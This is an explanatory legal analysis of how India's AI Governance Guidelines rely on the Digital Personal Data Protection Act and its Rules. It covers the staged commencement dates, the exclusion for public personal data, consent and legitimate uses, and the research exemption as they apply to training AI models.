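# India's AI Governance Guidelines and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act

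## What are the guidelines and the Act, and how are they connected?

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) ("the Guidelines") are a policy document on artificial intelligence. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them for India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which released them on 5 November 2025. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 ("the Act") is India's general law on digital personal data. Parliament enacted it in August 2023 but left the starting date to the government, which waited until it had written the detailed rules the Act depends on. MeitY notified these rules, the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* ("the Rules"), about a week after it released the Guidelines.

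The two are connected because Ravindran's committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage and relied on existing Indian laws, which for personal data means the Act. The committee also listed several points on which it is unclear how the Act applies to AI. Most of them concern when a developer may train a model on information about people.

### The Act in outline

The Act puts duties on data fiduciaries. The official text on India Code, the government's online collection of statutes, defines a data fiduciary as any person who, alone or with others, "determines the purpose and means of processing of personal data". This can be a bank or a company that trains a language model. The Act protects data principals, the individuals to whom the data relates. The term also includes the parents or guardian of a child and the lawful guardian who acts for a person with a disability. Nadkarni,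 in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals, put the number of Indian internet users the law covers at about 800 million.

Under the Act's basic rule, a data fiduciary may process personal data only for a lawful purpose, and only if the data principal has consented or the purpose is one of the "legitimate uses" that the Act lists as needing no consent. One such use is the State's handling of data to issue a subsidy, licence or permit.

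Purpose limitation means that a fiduciary may use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them. A consent manager is a company, registered with the Data Protection Board, through which people give, review and withdraw consent. The Board inquires into breaches and imposes penalties. The government can also designate some organisations as significant data fiduciaries. These must also carry out an impact assessment and an audit every twelve months, and check that their technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are not likely to put people's rights at risk.

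Two exceptions in the Act are important for AI. The public-data exclusion in section 3(c)(ii) places certain personal data that people have made public outside the Act. The research exemption in section 17(2)(b) relaxes the Act's duties for research, archiving and statistics if set conditions are met.

### Who wrote the Guidelines

Two committees with some members in common worked on the text. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. That November the group created a subcommittee on AI governance, whose members included Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma. The subcommittee wrote a draft report on "AI Governance Guidelines Development", and MeitY published it for comment in January 2025. According to the Guidelines' annexure on the committees' background, the draft received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities,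 think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals.

MeitY was also consulting on the draft Rules under the Act. It had published them on 3 January 2025 and given the public 45 days to object. PIB, the government's press office, later counted 6,915 inputs. The people working on AI policy could therefore already see the draft Rules, though not the final ones.

In July 2025 MeitY formed the drafting committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments on the subcommittee's report and write the final Guidelines. Ghosh, a fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT, served with him again. The committee's eleven members also included three MeitY officials, a partner in the law firm Trilegal and the technology policy researcher Amlan Mohanty. The subcommittee and the drafting committee had the same terms of reference,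 which were to develop a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while mitigating risks to individuals and society, and to provide practical guidance to industry and regulators.

### Why the committee proposed no AI law

The Guidelines are not legally binding, and the committee's advice to industry starts with complying with India's existing laws. The Act and the Rules therefore determine what a developer must do with personal data.

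The committee justified leaving it there by claiming that existing law can deal with many of the risks. For instance, the Information Technology Act 2000 and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, already cover impersonation by deepfake. The committee pointed to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act to deal with the use of personal data without consent to train a model. It preferred that the regulators of finance, telecoms and other sectors govern what AI does in their fields, and that nobody regulate the underlying technology itself. Under one of its seven guiding principles, "Innovation over Restraint", responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal.

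The committee thought existing law was inadequate as it stood. It called for timely and consistent enforcement and an urgent review to find gaps. It gave the example of the law against prenatal sex selection, which predates AI models that read radiology images and could reveal the sex of a foetus. Under its plan, amendments would be proposed in the short term and made in the medium term, with new laws in the long term if emerging risks require them.

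Those amendments could either loosen or strengthen data protection. The committee's recommendations mention data protection and copyright as areas for targeted changes "to encourage innovation", which sounds like loosening. Elsewhere, the committee acknowledged that people might need additional rights, such as data portability, to give them more control over their data.

The argument that existing laws are sufficient holds for personal data only if the Act provides usable rules for AI training. The committee cites the Act as an example of sufficient law, but a page later it lists open questions that put this in doubt. The annexure on current laws does not resolve them, because it describes the Act as prohibiting all processing without consent. This description is stricter than the Act itself, since it omits the legitimate uses and the public-data exclusion.

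### The open questions on data protection

The list stands in part 2.3 of the Guidelines, under "Data Protection", and takes up a single sentence. The committee named these issues:

- **Training on public personal data.** Developers train many models on large collections of publicly available data, and such collections contain facts about people. The committee asked how far the Act's exemptions reach when the data are already public.
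- **Collection and purpose limitation.** The committee asked whether these principles are compatible with the way modern AI systems operate. The difficulty is easy to see. A shop that collects an address to deliver a parcel can state its purpose beforehand, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot say what people will later use the model for, and may want to reuse data that someone gathered for another reason.
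- **Consent managers and notices.** What role should consent managers play in AI workflows? The committee tied this to the value of "dynamic and contextual notices", meaning notices that adapt to the situation, in a world of ambient computing and of AI that takes in sound and images as well as text. A microphone in a room, say, may pick up a visitor who has never seen a consent screen.
- **Research and legitimate use.** The committee asked how much AI development fits within the research exemption and the legitimate uses. Much turns on this for a developer that has no consent and whose data are not public.

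The sentence ends with "various other issues", so the committee did not mean the list to be complete. Its notes trace some of the questions to a 2024 analysis by Bilal Mohamed for the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, and to an August 2025 news report that the Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, was worried about how a clause of the Act would affect model training. At least part of the list therefore reflects companies' complaints.

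The committee did not resolve these issues. It called resolving them central to a robust AI governance framework, thought some might need changes to legislation, and recommended a detailed review by bodies such as the AI Governance Group, an inter-agency body proposed in the same document. Leaving the issues open is odd for a policy that relies on existing law, but it is defensible because the Rules were still in draft and a committee that writes voluntary guidance cannot settle the meaning of a statute.

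### When the Rules take effect

The committee wrote that the Act would be in force once the government notified the Rules, but notification started only a small part of it. MeitY set three stages for the Act in a gazette notification, *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2025), and rule 1 of the Rules follows the same stages.

| In force from | Sections of the Act | Rules | Main content |
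|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | 1(2), 2, 18–26, 35, 38–43, 44(1) and (3) | 1, 2, 17–21 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board, the power to make rules |
| 13 November 2026 | 6(9), 27(1)(d) | 4 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | 3–5, the rest of 6, 7–17, the rest of 27, 28–34, 36, 37, 44(2) | 3, 5–16, 22, 23 | Scope and exclusions, consent, legitimate uses, duties, rights, the research exemption, penalties |

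The last row covers nearly everything that matters to an AI developer, including the requirement of consent or a legitimate use, the public-data exclusion and the research exemption. As of December 2026, none of these provisions is in force. A developer who trains a model on personal data does not yet need a ground under the Act, but will need one from 13 May 2027.

Verma (2026) notes in *DPDP Dilemma* that rule 4 came into force on 13 November 2026 and that companies may now apply to the Board for registration as consent managers. But the Board had nobody to decide on applications, because the government had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, a ministry official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

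Other sources give dates one day later. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* counts from 14 November 2025 and gives a deadline of 14 May 2027, and PIB also dates the notification to 14 November. The gazette text of the Rules is dated 13 November, the official text of the Act on India Code gives the 13th as the first commencement date, and SCC Online's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* has the same three dates as the table. The Rules may have been signed a day before they were published in the gazette, and the periods run from publication. The gazette reference number in PAI's *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, contains the digits 14112025, which may refer to 14 November 2025. A company that is ready by 13 May 2027 will meet the deadline under either date.

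MeitY has since corrected the Rules without changing the dates. *Corrigenda to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), issued that December, fixed typing errors, including one in rule 1, where the periods now run from publication "in the Official Gazette" instead of "of this Gazette". MeitY issued another corrigendum in February 2026, according to Simpliance's *Notification regarding corrigendum to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2026). As of September 2026, the list of official instruments in DPDP Wiki's *Notifications, corrigenda and official documents* included no substantive amendment of the Rules, but the list is incomplete and omits the February corrigendum.

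The DPDP (Removal of Difficulties) Order 2026, a more substantial instrument, followed in the autumn. According to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), it clarifies consent requirements for children and persons with disabilities, and the duty to audit data. The drafting committee's list included none of these subjects.

### Whether the Rules answered the list

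The Rules made under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act do not address public personal data. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology made each of the twenty-three rules under a particular section of the Act, and none was made under section 3, which contains the exclusion for public data.

The Rules add detail on purpose limitation but do not resolve the problem. Rule 3 requires a fiduciary that asks for consent to give an itemised description of the data and to state the specified purpose or purposes, along with the goods, services or uses that the processing will enable. If anything, this makes the committee's question harder to answer, because a developer must now state in advance purposes and uses that are hard to specify for a general-purpose model.

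Rule 3 requires a notice to be in clear and plain language, and people must be able to understand it independently of any other information from the fiduciary. The rule doesn't forbid a notice that changes with the context, but it doesn't explain how one would work. Rule 4 sets out how a consent manager registers and how the Board supervises it, with no special provision for AI workflows.

The rules come closest to an answer on research. Rule 16 and the Second Schedule set the standards that processing must meet to qualify for the research exemption. It is unclear whether building a commercial model counts as research, since "research" is not among the four terms defined in rule 2. Rule 5 elaborates only one of the legitimate uses, the one for subsidies, licences and other benefits from the State, which is of little use to a private developer.

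A later government explainer fits this reading. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), dated 15 February 2026, three months after the Rules, still lists the application of data protection principles to AI development among the regulatory gaps, and targeted amendments on data protection among the recommendations.

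## Does the Act let developers train AI on personal data that is already public?

Once section 3 of the Act comes into force on 13 May 2027, developers may train models on personal data without following the Act if the person concerned has published the data or somebody else had a legal duty to publish it. For all other personal data on the open web, they will need consent or another ground in the Act. Other people write much of what the web contains about any individual, so the Act will still cover a lot of ordinary web text.

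### What the exclusion covers

Section 3(c)(ii), in the official text on India Code, exempts from the Act personal data "made or caused to be made publicly available" by the data principal (the person the data relate to) or by someone required to make the data public under a law in force in India. In the section's illustration, X makes her personal data public on social media while blogging her views, so the Act does not apply.

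Whether the Act applies therefore depends on who published the data. India Briefing's *DPDP Act* (2026) warns companies that being able to find data online is not enough to exempt them. The legal duty to publish must come from Indian law, so a register that is public only under British law does not qualify. The duty must also cover the data in question. If the law requires a company to publish a director's name and the company adds her mobile number, the Act still applies to the number.

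The exclusion removes the data from the whole Act, not only from the consent rule. Under the Act, a developer who trains on excluded data does not have to notify the person, keep to a stated purpose, secure the data or report a breach. The person cannot use the Act to see, correct or erase the data. Other exceptions in the Act are narrower. For example, police investigating an offence are exempt from most of it under section 17(1)(c) but must still take reasonable security safeguards. Darugar and Rajkotwala, in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, add that the exclusion has no limit on scale, purpose or duration, and that the Act gives no reason for it.

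The earlier draft bill, which MeitY published for comment in November 2022, kept public data inside the law. Its clause 8 listed the processing of publicly available personal data among the public-interest purposes for which a person would be treated as having consented. Developers would not have had to ask for consent, but they would still have had other duties, such as keeping the data secure. The 2023 bill replaced this with a full exclusion that depends on who published the data. It passed both houses of Parliament and received presidential assent in just over a week, according to *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* (Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2023).

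### Five items about one person

Suppose a scraper collects five items about Meera, a company director in Pune.

| Item | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her post on her own open blog | No | She published it |
| A filing that names her, which Indian law obliges her company to publish | No | The company had a legal duty |
| A friend's public photograph of her | Yes, unless she caused the posting | The friend is not Meera and had no duty |
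| A copy of the filing on a business website | Disputed, probably not | The data are the same, but the website had no duty |
| A leaked customer database with her address | Yes | Neither Meera nor anyone with a duty published it |

A single blog post can contain both data the Act excludes and data it covers. If Meera's post also describes her brother's illness, the Act still covers his data because he did not publish them. Pictures of a child that the parents post publicly, however, seem to fall outside the Act, because its definition of a data principal includes a child's parents.

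The filing's argument depends on other laws continuing to require publication, and the Act may weaken some of them. Section 44(3), already in force, amends the Right to Information Act so that public authorities may withhold any information relating to personal information. If an authority may withhold a record, it is harder to argue that the law requires it to publish the record.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* supports the table's answer on the photograph: the Act still covers data that others share on blogs, social media or directories. However, the scope of the word "caused" is unclear. Meera has plainly caused the publication if she asked her friend to upload the picture, but it is less clear whether she has if the friend merely tagged her. Kaur and Thakare, writing as law students, raise the tagging case and that of a person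 whose name appears in the public minutes of a meeting. The Act does not define "caused" or require intent or knowledge. A narrow reading seems better because the Act's illustration describes someone who published her own data while blogging, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

The Act covers personal data in most journalism, as it does the photograph. A newspaper has no legal duty to report on Meera's divorce, so the Act applies when a developer trains on her data in its archive. It also applies to reporters. Lawyers quoted in Business Standard's *DPDP Act lacks clear safeguards for investigative journalism* (2026) point out that the Act has no exemption for journalism, and that reporters cannot reasonably ask the people they investigate for consent.

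Whether the Act covers the copied filing depends on whether the exclusion attaches to the information or to each copy of it. The Act defines personal data as "any data about an individual" who is identifiable, which suggests that the exclusion attaches to the information. On that reading, once the company has published Meera's directorship under a legal duty, that fact would stay outside the Act wherever it appears. The Act would still cover anything the website adds, such as a remark about her debts. Awkwardly, an address that Meera had put on her public profile would also be outside the Act when taken from the leaked database. The alternative is to test each publication separately. Darugar and Rajkotwala say the Act is unclear about scraped, cached and derivative datasets, and want the Data Protection Board to issue guidance.

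A developer cannot exempt a whole dataset because part of it qualifies. The Act still applies to the photograph and the leaked address after the developer has mixed them with a million blog posts. The blog posts also remain excluded, because India Briefing finds nothing in the Act that ends the exclusion merely because a company combines excluded data or trains AI on them. The exclusion less clearly covers new conclusions about a person, such as a model's inference from Meera's posts that she is ill, because she never published that information.

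These answers are for developers the Act covers. Under section 3(b), it doesn't cover a company that processes data abroad without any connection to offering goods or services to people in India, so such a company could use even the friend's photograph.

### If she deletes the post

Suppose Meera deletes her blog post a year after the scraper copied it. The Future of Privacy Forum raised the question of whether the developer may keep the copy before the Rules existed, and the Rules do not resolve it. On one reading, the developer may keep the copy indefinitely because she once made the data public. On another, the data must still be public when the developer uses them. Storage counts as processing under the Act, so the developer would then need consent or another ground to keep the copy from the day of the deletion.

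The stricter reading would give Meera only limited help. The right to erasure in section 12 covers only data that she consented to have processed, and she never gave this developer consent, so she would have to complain that the developer has no legal ground for keeping her data. Even if the developer deleted its stored copy, the trained model would not change. Darugar and Rajkotwala argue that nobody can meaningfully isolate or remove personal data once a model has been trained on it. The Act has no rule on whether a model contains personal data.

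### The industry's objection

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) thinks the exclusion is too narrow to use. According to Lokmat Times' *IAMAI seeks amendment to use publicly available personal data for AI training* (2025), the association argued that AI companies cannot practically verify whether users volunteered every piece of data. In August 2025 it asked the government for an amendment removing the legal barriers to training and fine-tuning on publicly available personal data, and for an exemption under section 17(5) in the meantime.

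The Act's text supports much of this complaint. Section 3(c)(ii) makes no allowance for honest mistakes. If a scraper mistakes a friend's photograph of Meera for a self-portrait, the developer has processed her data without a legal ground, however careful the checks were. California's privacy law is more lenient because it also excludes information that a business "reasonably believes" the consumer made public. Kaur and Thakare describe those words as a safeguard for consumers, but the words also protect a business whose reasonable belief is mistaken.

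The problem affects research groups as well as large companies. Ayush Sahay, a lawyer writing for IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, describes a research collective that wanted to build a multilingual model from parliamentary debates, archive broadcasts and recorded lectures, but was unsure whether it could lawfully use them.

Still, the difficulty varies by source. A developer can tell an official register from a discussion forum, and can record where each collection came from, as India Briefing advises. But these steps cannot establish the status of every item in a crawl of billions of pages. IAMAI's argument is therefore a good case for a defence of reasonable belief, but a weaker one for exempting all public data, because people who never chose to make their data public would lose their protection. Unless Parliament drafted such an amendment carefully, it could even cover the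 leaked database.

Section 17(5) would be faster. It lets the central government exempt a data fiduciary, or a class of them, from any provision of the Act for a specified period by issuing a notification. The government has five years to use this power. Under section 1(2), that period starts when section 17 comes into force, so it runs from May 2027 to May 2032. The government must issue the notification by then, but the exemption could continue afterwards. It would have to define a class of companies, such as developers of AI models, because it cannot use this power to exempt a type of data.

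Section 17(5) also sets no conditions for exemptions. Sahay would give startups and researchers temporary relief if they kept data reasonably secure and followed purpose limitation. Anandan (2026), in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, objects to the exemption power itself and calls the Act "a law that can be switched off". Parliament would have little role in exemptions, because section 41 requires the government to lay its rules and its notifications under sections 16 and 42 before both houses, but not its notifications under section 17(5).

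### The privacy objection

Other critics think the exclusion is too broad. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges of the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right, and that an intrusion must rest on law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Kaur and Thakare accept that the State could have a legitimate aim, such as promoting AI, but argue that the exclusion fails the other two requirements. They find "caused to be made publicly available" too vague for people to know when they lose protection. They also consider a total exclusion disproportionate because Europe and California manage without one.

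The point about vagueness is valid for people like the tagged friend, but it doesn't affect the blogger's case. A court could also resolve the vagueness by interpreting "caused" narrowly.

The point about proportionality is harder to apply because the Puttaswamy test limits what the State does to people, whereas the exclusion mostly leaves private companies unregulated. Kaur and Thakare answer that the judgment also obliges the State to enact effective data protection, but a court that agreed would still have to decide how much protection is enough. The test applies more directly when the police scrape public posts. Darugar and Rajkotwala conclude that courts and regulators must apply the exclusion, but narrowly, unless a court strikes it down or reads it down.

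Kaur and Thakare's better example is American land records. Governments digitised them for convenience, and companies then traded the contents for marketing. The Act would not stop companies in India from doing the same with any record that the law requires somebody to publish. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters, is a weaker example because people who post for friends or answer a quiz have not clearly made their data public.

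The Supreme Court is hearing challenges to the Act, though the exclusion is not their main target. The lead petition, filed by the transparency activist Venkatesh Nayak in February 2026, challenges sections 17(1)(c), 17(2), 33(1), 36 and 44(3) and two of the Rules (Supreme Court Observer, *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2026). The Court refused to suspend the Act that month. In March it said it would examine what counts as public and private data (Bawa, *'Interesting Question Is What's Public Data & Personal Data?'*, 2026). This is the closest it has come to addressing the exclusion.

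The government had still not filed its written response after a hearing on 7 August. Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* summarises connected petitions on matters such as journalism, surveillance and the right to information. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) covered another petition, which the Court listed for 17 November with the pending ones. As of early December 2026, no reported judgment interprets section 3(c)(ii).

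### What ministers and the Guidelines say

Ministers have answered questions in Parliament as if the exclusion did not exist. In a written reply to the upper house on 7 February 2025, the junior minister Jitin Prasada said the Act requires organisations that scrape publicly available user data to obtain consent (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Web Scraping for Training AI Models*, 2025). IAPP describes a similar answer from August 2024, as do Darugar and Rajkotwala. In December 2025, shortly after the government had notified the Act's starting dates, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told the lower house that anyone who uses a citizen's personal data would need consent, according to The Tribune.

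These answers are broadly right about the friend's photograph but wrong about Meera's own blog post. A minister's answer cannot amend a statute, so the Act's text should prevail. But a developer who relies on the exclusion is going against the stated view of the ministry responsible for the Act.

The Guidelines similarly overstate the Act's reach when they cite it as the law that deals with training on personal data without consent. The Act's consent rules do not apply to data it excludes, and voluntary guidelines cannot create such rules. Any protection for the blog post must therefore come from outside the Act, which weakens the Guidelines' case for relying on existing law.

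### The European rule

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exclusion for public data, so a developer who scrapes a personal blog needs a legal basis. This is often a "legitimate interest", which the developer must weigh against the blogger's rights. The blogger can still object and seek erasure. Whether the person published the data matters mainly for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Article 9 generally prohibits processing sensitive data but lifts the ban for data "manifestly made public" by the person, though the GDPR's other duties still apply. Singapore takes a middle course by not requiring consent for publicly available data but keeping other duties in place.

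India's rules are looser than Europe's for the blog post but in some cases stricter for the photograph. The Act does not recognise legitimate interests as a ground for using personal data, so a developer who wants the friend's photograph needs Meera's consent or one of the Act's listed legitimate uses. In Europe, the same developer could try to justify using the photograph by weighing its interests against Meera's.

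### Other laws that limit scraping

Section 38 keeps other Indian laws in force alongside the Act. India Briefing lists those on website terms and contracts, intellectual property, confidentiality, particular sectors and unauthorised access to computers. Copyright may matter most for Meera's blog post, because she owns the text even though the Act no longer protects the facts in it.

Prasada's reply relied on section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computer systems. Sahay objects that this does not address scraping pages that anyone can open. A website owner could answer that section 43 also covers copying data without the owner's permission, and that the site's terms prohibit this. But that claim would belong to the website owner and would do little to help the people whose data are on the site.

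## Can consent and the Act's other permissions cover AI training on data that is not public?

Consent can cover training for a narrow purpose that a company can describe in advance, such as teaching a chatbot to answer a bank's customers, but it is poorly suited to a general-purpose model. The Act also allows some "legitimate uses" without consent, but few of them apply to private developers. Its research exemption probably covers experiments but not the products that follow. All these provisions take effect on 13 May 2027.

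### What consent requires

Section 5(1) (official text on India Code) requires a fiduciary to give the person a notice with or before any request for consent. The notice must describe the data and the purpose, and explain how to withdraw consent, raise a grievance and complain to the Data Protection Board. The person can choose to read it in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. Under Rule 3, the notice must also itemise the data and specifically describe its uses.

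Section 6(1) requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given by a clear affirmative action, so silence is not enough. Consent covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. In the Act's illustration, a user agrees to let a telemedicine app access her phone contacts, but her consent does not cover them because the app can provide telemedicine without them. If a dispute arises, the fiduciary must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent (section 6(10)).

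People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it (section 6(4)). The fiduciary must then stop processing their data within a reasonable time and make its contractors stop (section 6(6)), but its earlier processing remains lawful (section 6(5)). Section 8(7) requires it to erase the data on withdrawal, or sooner if the purpose has ended, unless a law requires the fiduciary to keep it. People can also request erasure under section 12(3).

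These requirements are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Its developer cannot list every use beforehand, and a notice that only mentions "training AI" is hardly specific. The necessity test barely limits the data used, because almost any text improves a general model slightly, so the developer could call all of it necessary. People may also withdraw consent after the model has been trained on their data, and stopping further processing then does little to undo the training.

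### A bank with a million conversations

Suppose an Indian bank holds a million customer-service conversations, one per customer, and wants to fine-tune a chatbot on them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* (Mohan, 2026) describes the Act as one of the toughest compliance tests for the financial sector.

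When the bank collected the conversations, it told customers that it would use them to answer questions and handle complaints, and the customers agreed. Section 5(2) lets a fiduciary keep relying on consent given before the Act commenced if it sends a new notice as soon as reasonably practicable. But these customers consented to customer service, and training a chatbot is a new purpose. If the original notice also mentioned "improving our services", the bank could argue that this includes training, but that would be risky because rule 3 requires notices to be specific. If the bank finishes training before 13 May 2027, the consent rules will not apply to that training, but they will apply to the conversations it still stores.

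The bank may not be allowed to keep old conversations for its own use. Once it has answered a customer's question, the purpose has ended, so it must erase the conversation unless a law requires it to keep it. Such laws are common. In one of the Act's illustrations, a bank must keep identity records for ten years after a customer closes an account. Rule 8(3) of the Rules made by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology also requires fiduciaries to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year after processing. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* points out that this duty was not in the draft Rules. The data must be kept for the purposes in the Seventh Schedule, which mostly concern the State's use of data. The bank may therefore have to store a conversation that it has no right to train on.

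So the bank asks for fresh consent. Its notice should list what the conversations contain, such as names, account details and voice recordings, and say that the bank will use them to fine-tune a customer-service chatbot. The bank should remove account numbers and addresses before fine-tuning, because a chatbot does not need them to learn how to explain a blocked card. It should not make consent a condition of keeping an account. For customers under 18, it needs a parent's verifiable consent under section 9. Some customers will also have discussed other people, such as a father and his pension. A customer cannot consent for her father, so the bank has to remove those details or find another ground for using them.

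The customers who agree may also differ from those who do not. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* gives the example of the Canadian Stroke Network, which in 2004 required hospitals to get each patient's consent before adding their records to a registry. In-hospital mortality was 6.9% among patients who consented and 21.7% among the rest, so the registry missed many of the most serious cases. iSPIRT has an interest in this argument because it promotes a scheme that relies less on individual consent, but the problem is real. The bank could similarly lose the conversations of its angriest customers, which may be the most useful for training the chatbot.

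### When 2% of customers withdraw

Suppose, optimistically, that every customer agrees and the bank trains its chatbot. If 2% of customers withdraw their consent a month later, that affects 20,000 conversations.

Deleting these from the dataset mostly requires good records. The bank has to find them in its training files, its backups and any contractor's copies, and stop using them. It probably cannot erase them straight away, because the one-year retention period appears to run from the last processing, which may be the training itself. In the illustration to rule 8(3), an e-book platform must keep a buyer's order details for a year even if she deletes her account. The bank would likewise have to move the 20,000 conversations to an archive that it does not train on.

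As with Meera's deleted blog post, deleting the customer's data does not change the trained model. The model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and no particular group of them corresponds to one customer. The original training remains lawful under section 6(5). Whether the bank may keep using the model depends on whether that use still processes the customer's data, and the Act has no rule on this. A sensible reading is that using the model processes her data if the chatbot can be made to reveal her address, but not if it only learned from her conversation how to apologise for a blocked card.

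Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list it among the technical measures that developers should explore, but it is not yet reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the models to 4-bit precision, a common way to make them cheaper to run, this rose to 83%. A bank that tested its chatbot before compressing it could therefore wrongly conclude that the data was gone.

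iSPIRT considers unlearning an unsolved problem unless the developer retrains the entire model, at a cost of millions of dollars. That is a serious obstacle for a company that trained a large model on personal data from the start. The bank has an easier option. It can return to the original model, which never saw the conversations, and repeat the fine-tuning on the remaining 980,000. This costs far less than training a large model, and the bank could do it every few months. The Act does not define the "reasonable time" within which it must act, so it is unclear how long the bank could wait.

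### Training without consent

Most of the nine legitimate uses listed in section 7 concern the State, court orders, emergencies or disasters. A government body might be able to train a model under section 7(c), which covers functions it performs under a law. Private developers have to rely mainly on sections 7(a) and 7(i).

Section 7(a) covers data that people volunteer for a specified purpose, unless they indicate that they do not consent to the use. In one illustration, a pharmacy customer gives her details and asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use the details to send it. The bank could try to use this as an opt-out scheme by displaying a notice in its chat window that it trains on conversations, and arguing that customers who keep typing have volunteered their data for training.

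This argument has some basis in the Act, which defines a "specified purpose" as the purpose mentioned in the fiduciary's notice. But it is probably wrong. In both of the section's illustrations, the company uses the data to do something the customer asked for. Someone who writes to the bank about a blocked card wants to use her card again. If a notice and her silence were enough, companies could also avoid the affirmative action that section 6 requires. Even if the argument succeeded, customers could object to the use and would have the same rights of access and erasure as those who consented.

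Section 7(i) covers purposes of employment and protecting an employer from loss or liability. The conversations also contain personal data about the bank's support staff, and the bank might rely on this clause to train a tool that coaches them. A chatbot that replaces the staff less clearly serves "the purposes of employment". The clause gives the bank little basis for using the customers' data. The bank might argue that a fraud-detection model protects it from loss, but the examples in the section, such as corporate espionage and trade secrets, suggest that the clause concerns risks from employees.

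Two exemptions in section 17 help particular companies. Under section 17(1)(d), an Indian company that processes data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client is exempt from most of the Act, though it must still keep the data secure. Indian law would therefore allow it to fine-tune a chatbot on a British bank's conversations without consent, although British law would still apply. Section 17(3) lets the government exempt startups and other chosen fiduciaries from the notice requirement and the general duty to erase data, but they would still need consent or a legitimate use.

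### Could commercial training count as research?

The research exemption in section 17(2)(b) would free the bank from the Act's rules on notice, consent, purpose and withdrawal, which would solve nearly all of its problems. To qualify, the processing must be necessary for research, archiving or statistics, nobody may use the data for a decision specific to a data principal, and the work must meet the standards in the Second Schedule to the Rules. These standards require the organisation to use only necessary data, secure it, keep it no longer than needed, make reasonable efforts to ensure it is accurate, and make someone accountable for meeting the standards.

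The research exemption does not exclude companies, and it does not require researchers to publish their results or obtain ethical approval. BioSpectrum India's *Can DPDPA's Research Exemption Power Private Sector Breakthroughs?* (2025) nonetheless expects a narrow interpretation, arguing that Indian policy usually restricts such exemptions for private, profit-driven research unless there is a clear public interest. The article appeared before the final Rules, which do not include a public-interest test.

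Commercial training could therefore qualify in some cases, but the exemption is a weak basis for a product. If the bank's engineers test whether fine-tuning reduces wrong answers, they are plausibly doing research. Once the bank offers the chatbot to customers, training for that service is hard to describe as necessary for research. A court could decide differently, since neither the Act nor the Rules define research.

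The ban on decisions about particular people creates another difficulty, because it can be read in two ways. Suppose the bank uses the conversations to train a model that decides who gets a refund. Meera's conversation helps to shape decisions about other customers, but the bank doesn't use it to decide her own refund. On a strict reading this breaks the condition, because the Act refers to a decision specific to "a Data Principal", which could be anyone. On a looser reading, the condition only stops the bank from using a person's data to make a decision about that person. The strict reading would exclude most credit-scoring and hiring models. A chatbot that only explains how to unblock a card would meet the condition on either reading.

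### Checks on algorithmic software

If the government designates the bank as a significant data fiduciary, Rule 13(3) requires the bank to check its algorithmic software for risks to people's rights, even if it has consent. The government can base the designation on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the data and the risk to those rights.

The rule covers software for hosting, displaying, uploading, modifying, publishing, transmitting, storing, updating or sharing personal data. The list omits training, and it also omits "use", which is part of the Act's definition of processing. The rule clearly applies to a chatbot that displays a customer's balance, but it is less clear whether it applies to training the chatbot, although training software does store and modify data. The Rules do not prescribe a test or explain whether "rights" means only those in the Act, such as erasure, or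 also includes a right to equal treatment. A bank could therefore formally comply without checking whether its chatbot serves Tamil and Hindi speakers equally well.

Under rule 13(4), the government can also require significant data fiduciaries to keep specified personal data in India. If the government specified banking conversations, the bank could not use a foreign cloud service to fine-tune its chatbot on them.

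### Consent managers, notices and data portability

The Guidelines discuss several ways to give people more control, including consent managers, which would make it easier to collect and withdraw consent. The bank could use a consent manager's platform to ask customers for permission to train on their conversations, and customers could later withdraw it there. Under the First Schedule to the Rules, the manager must act in the customer's interest, avoid conflicts of interest with fiduciaries, and keep a record of consents, notices and data sharing for at least seven years. It must not be able to read the data that pass through its platform.

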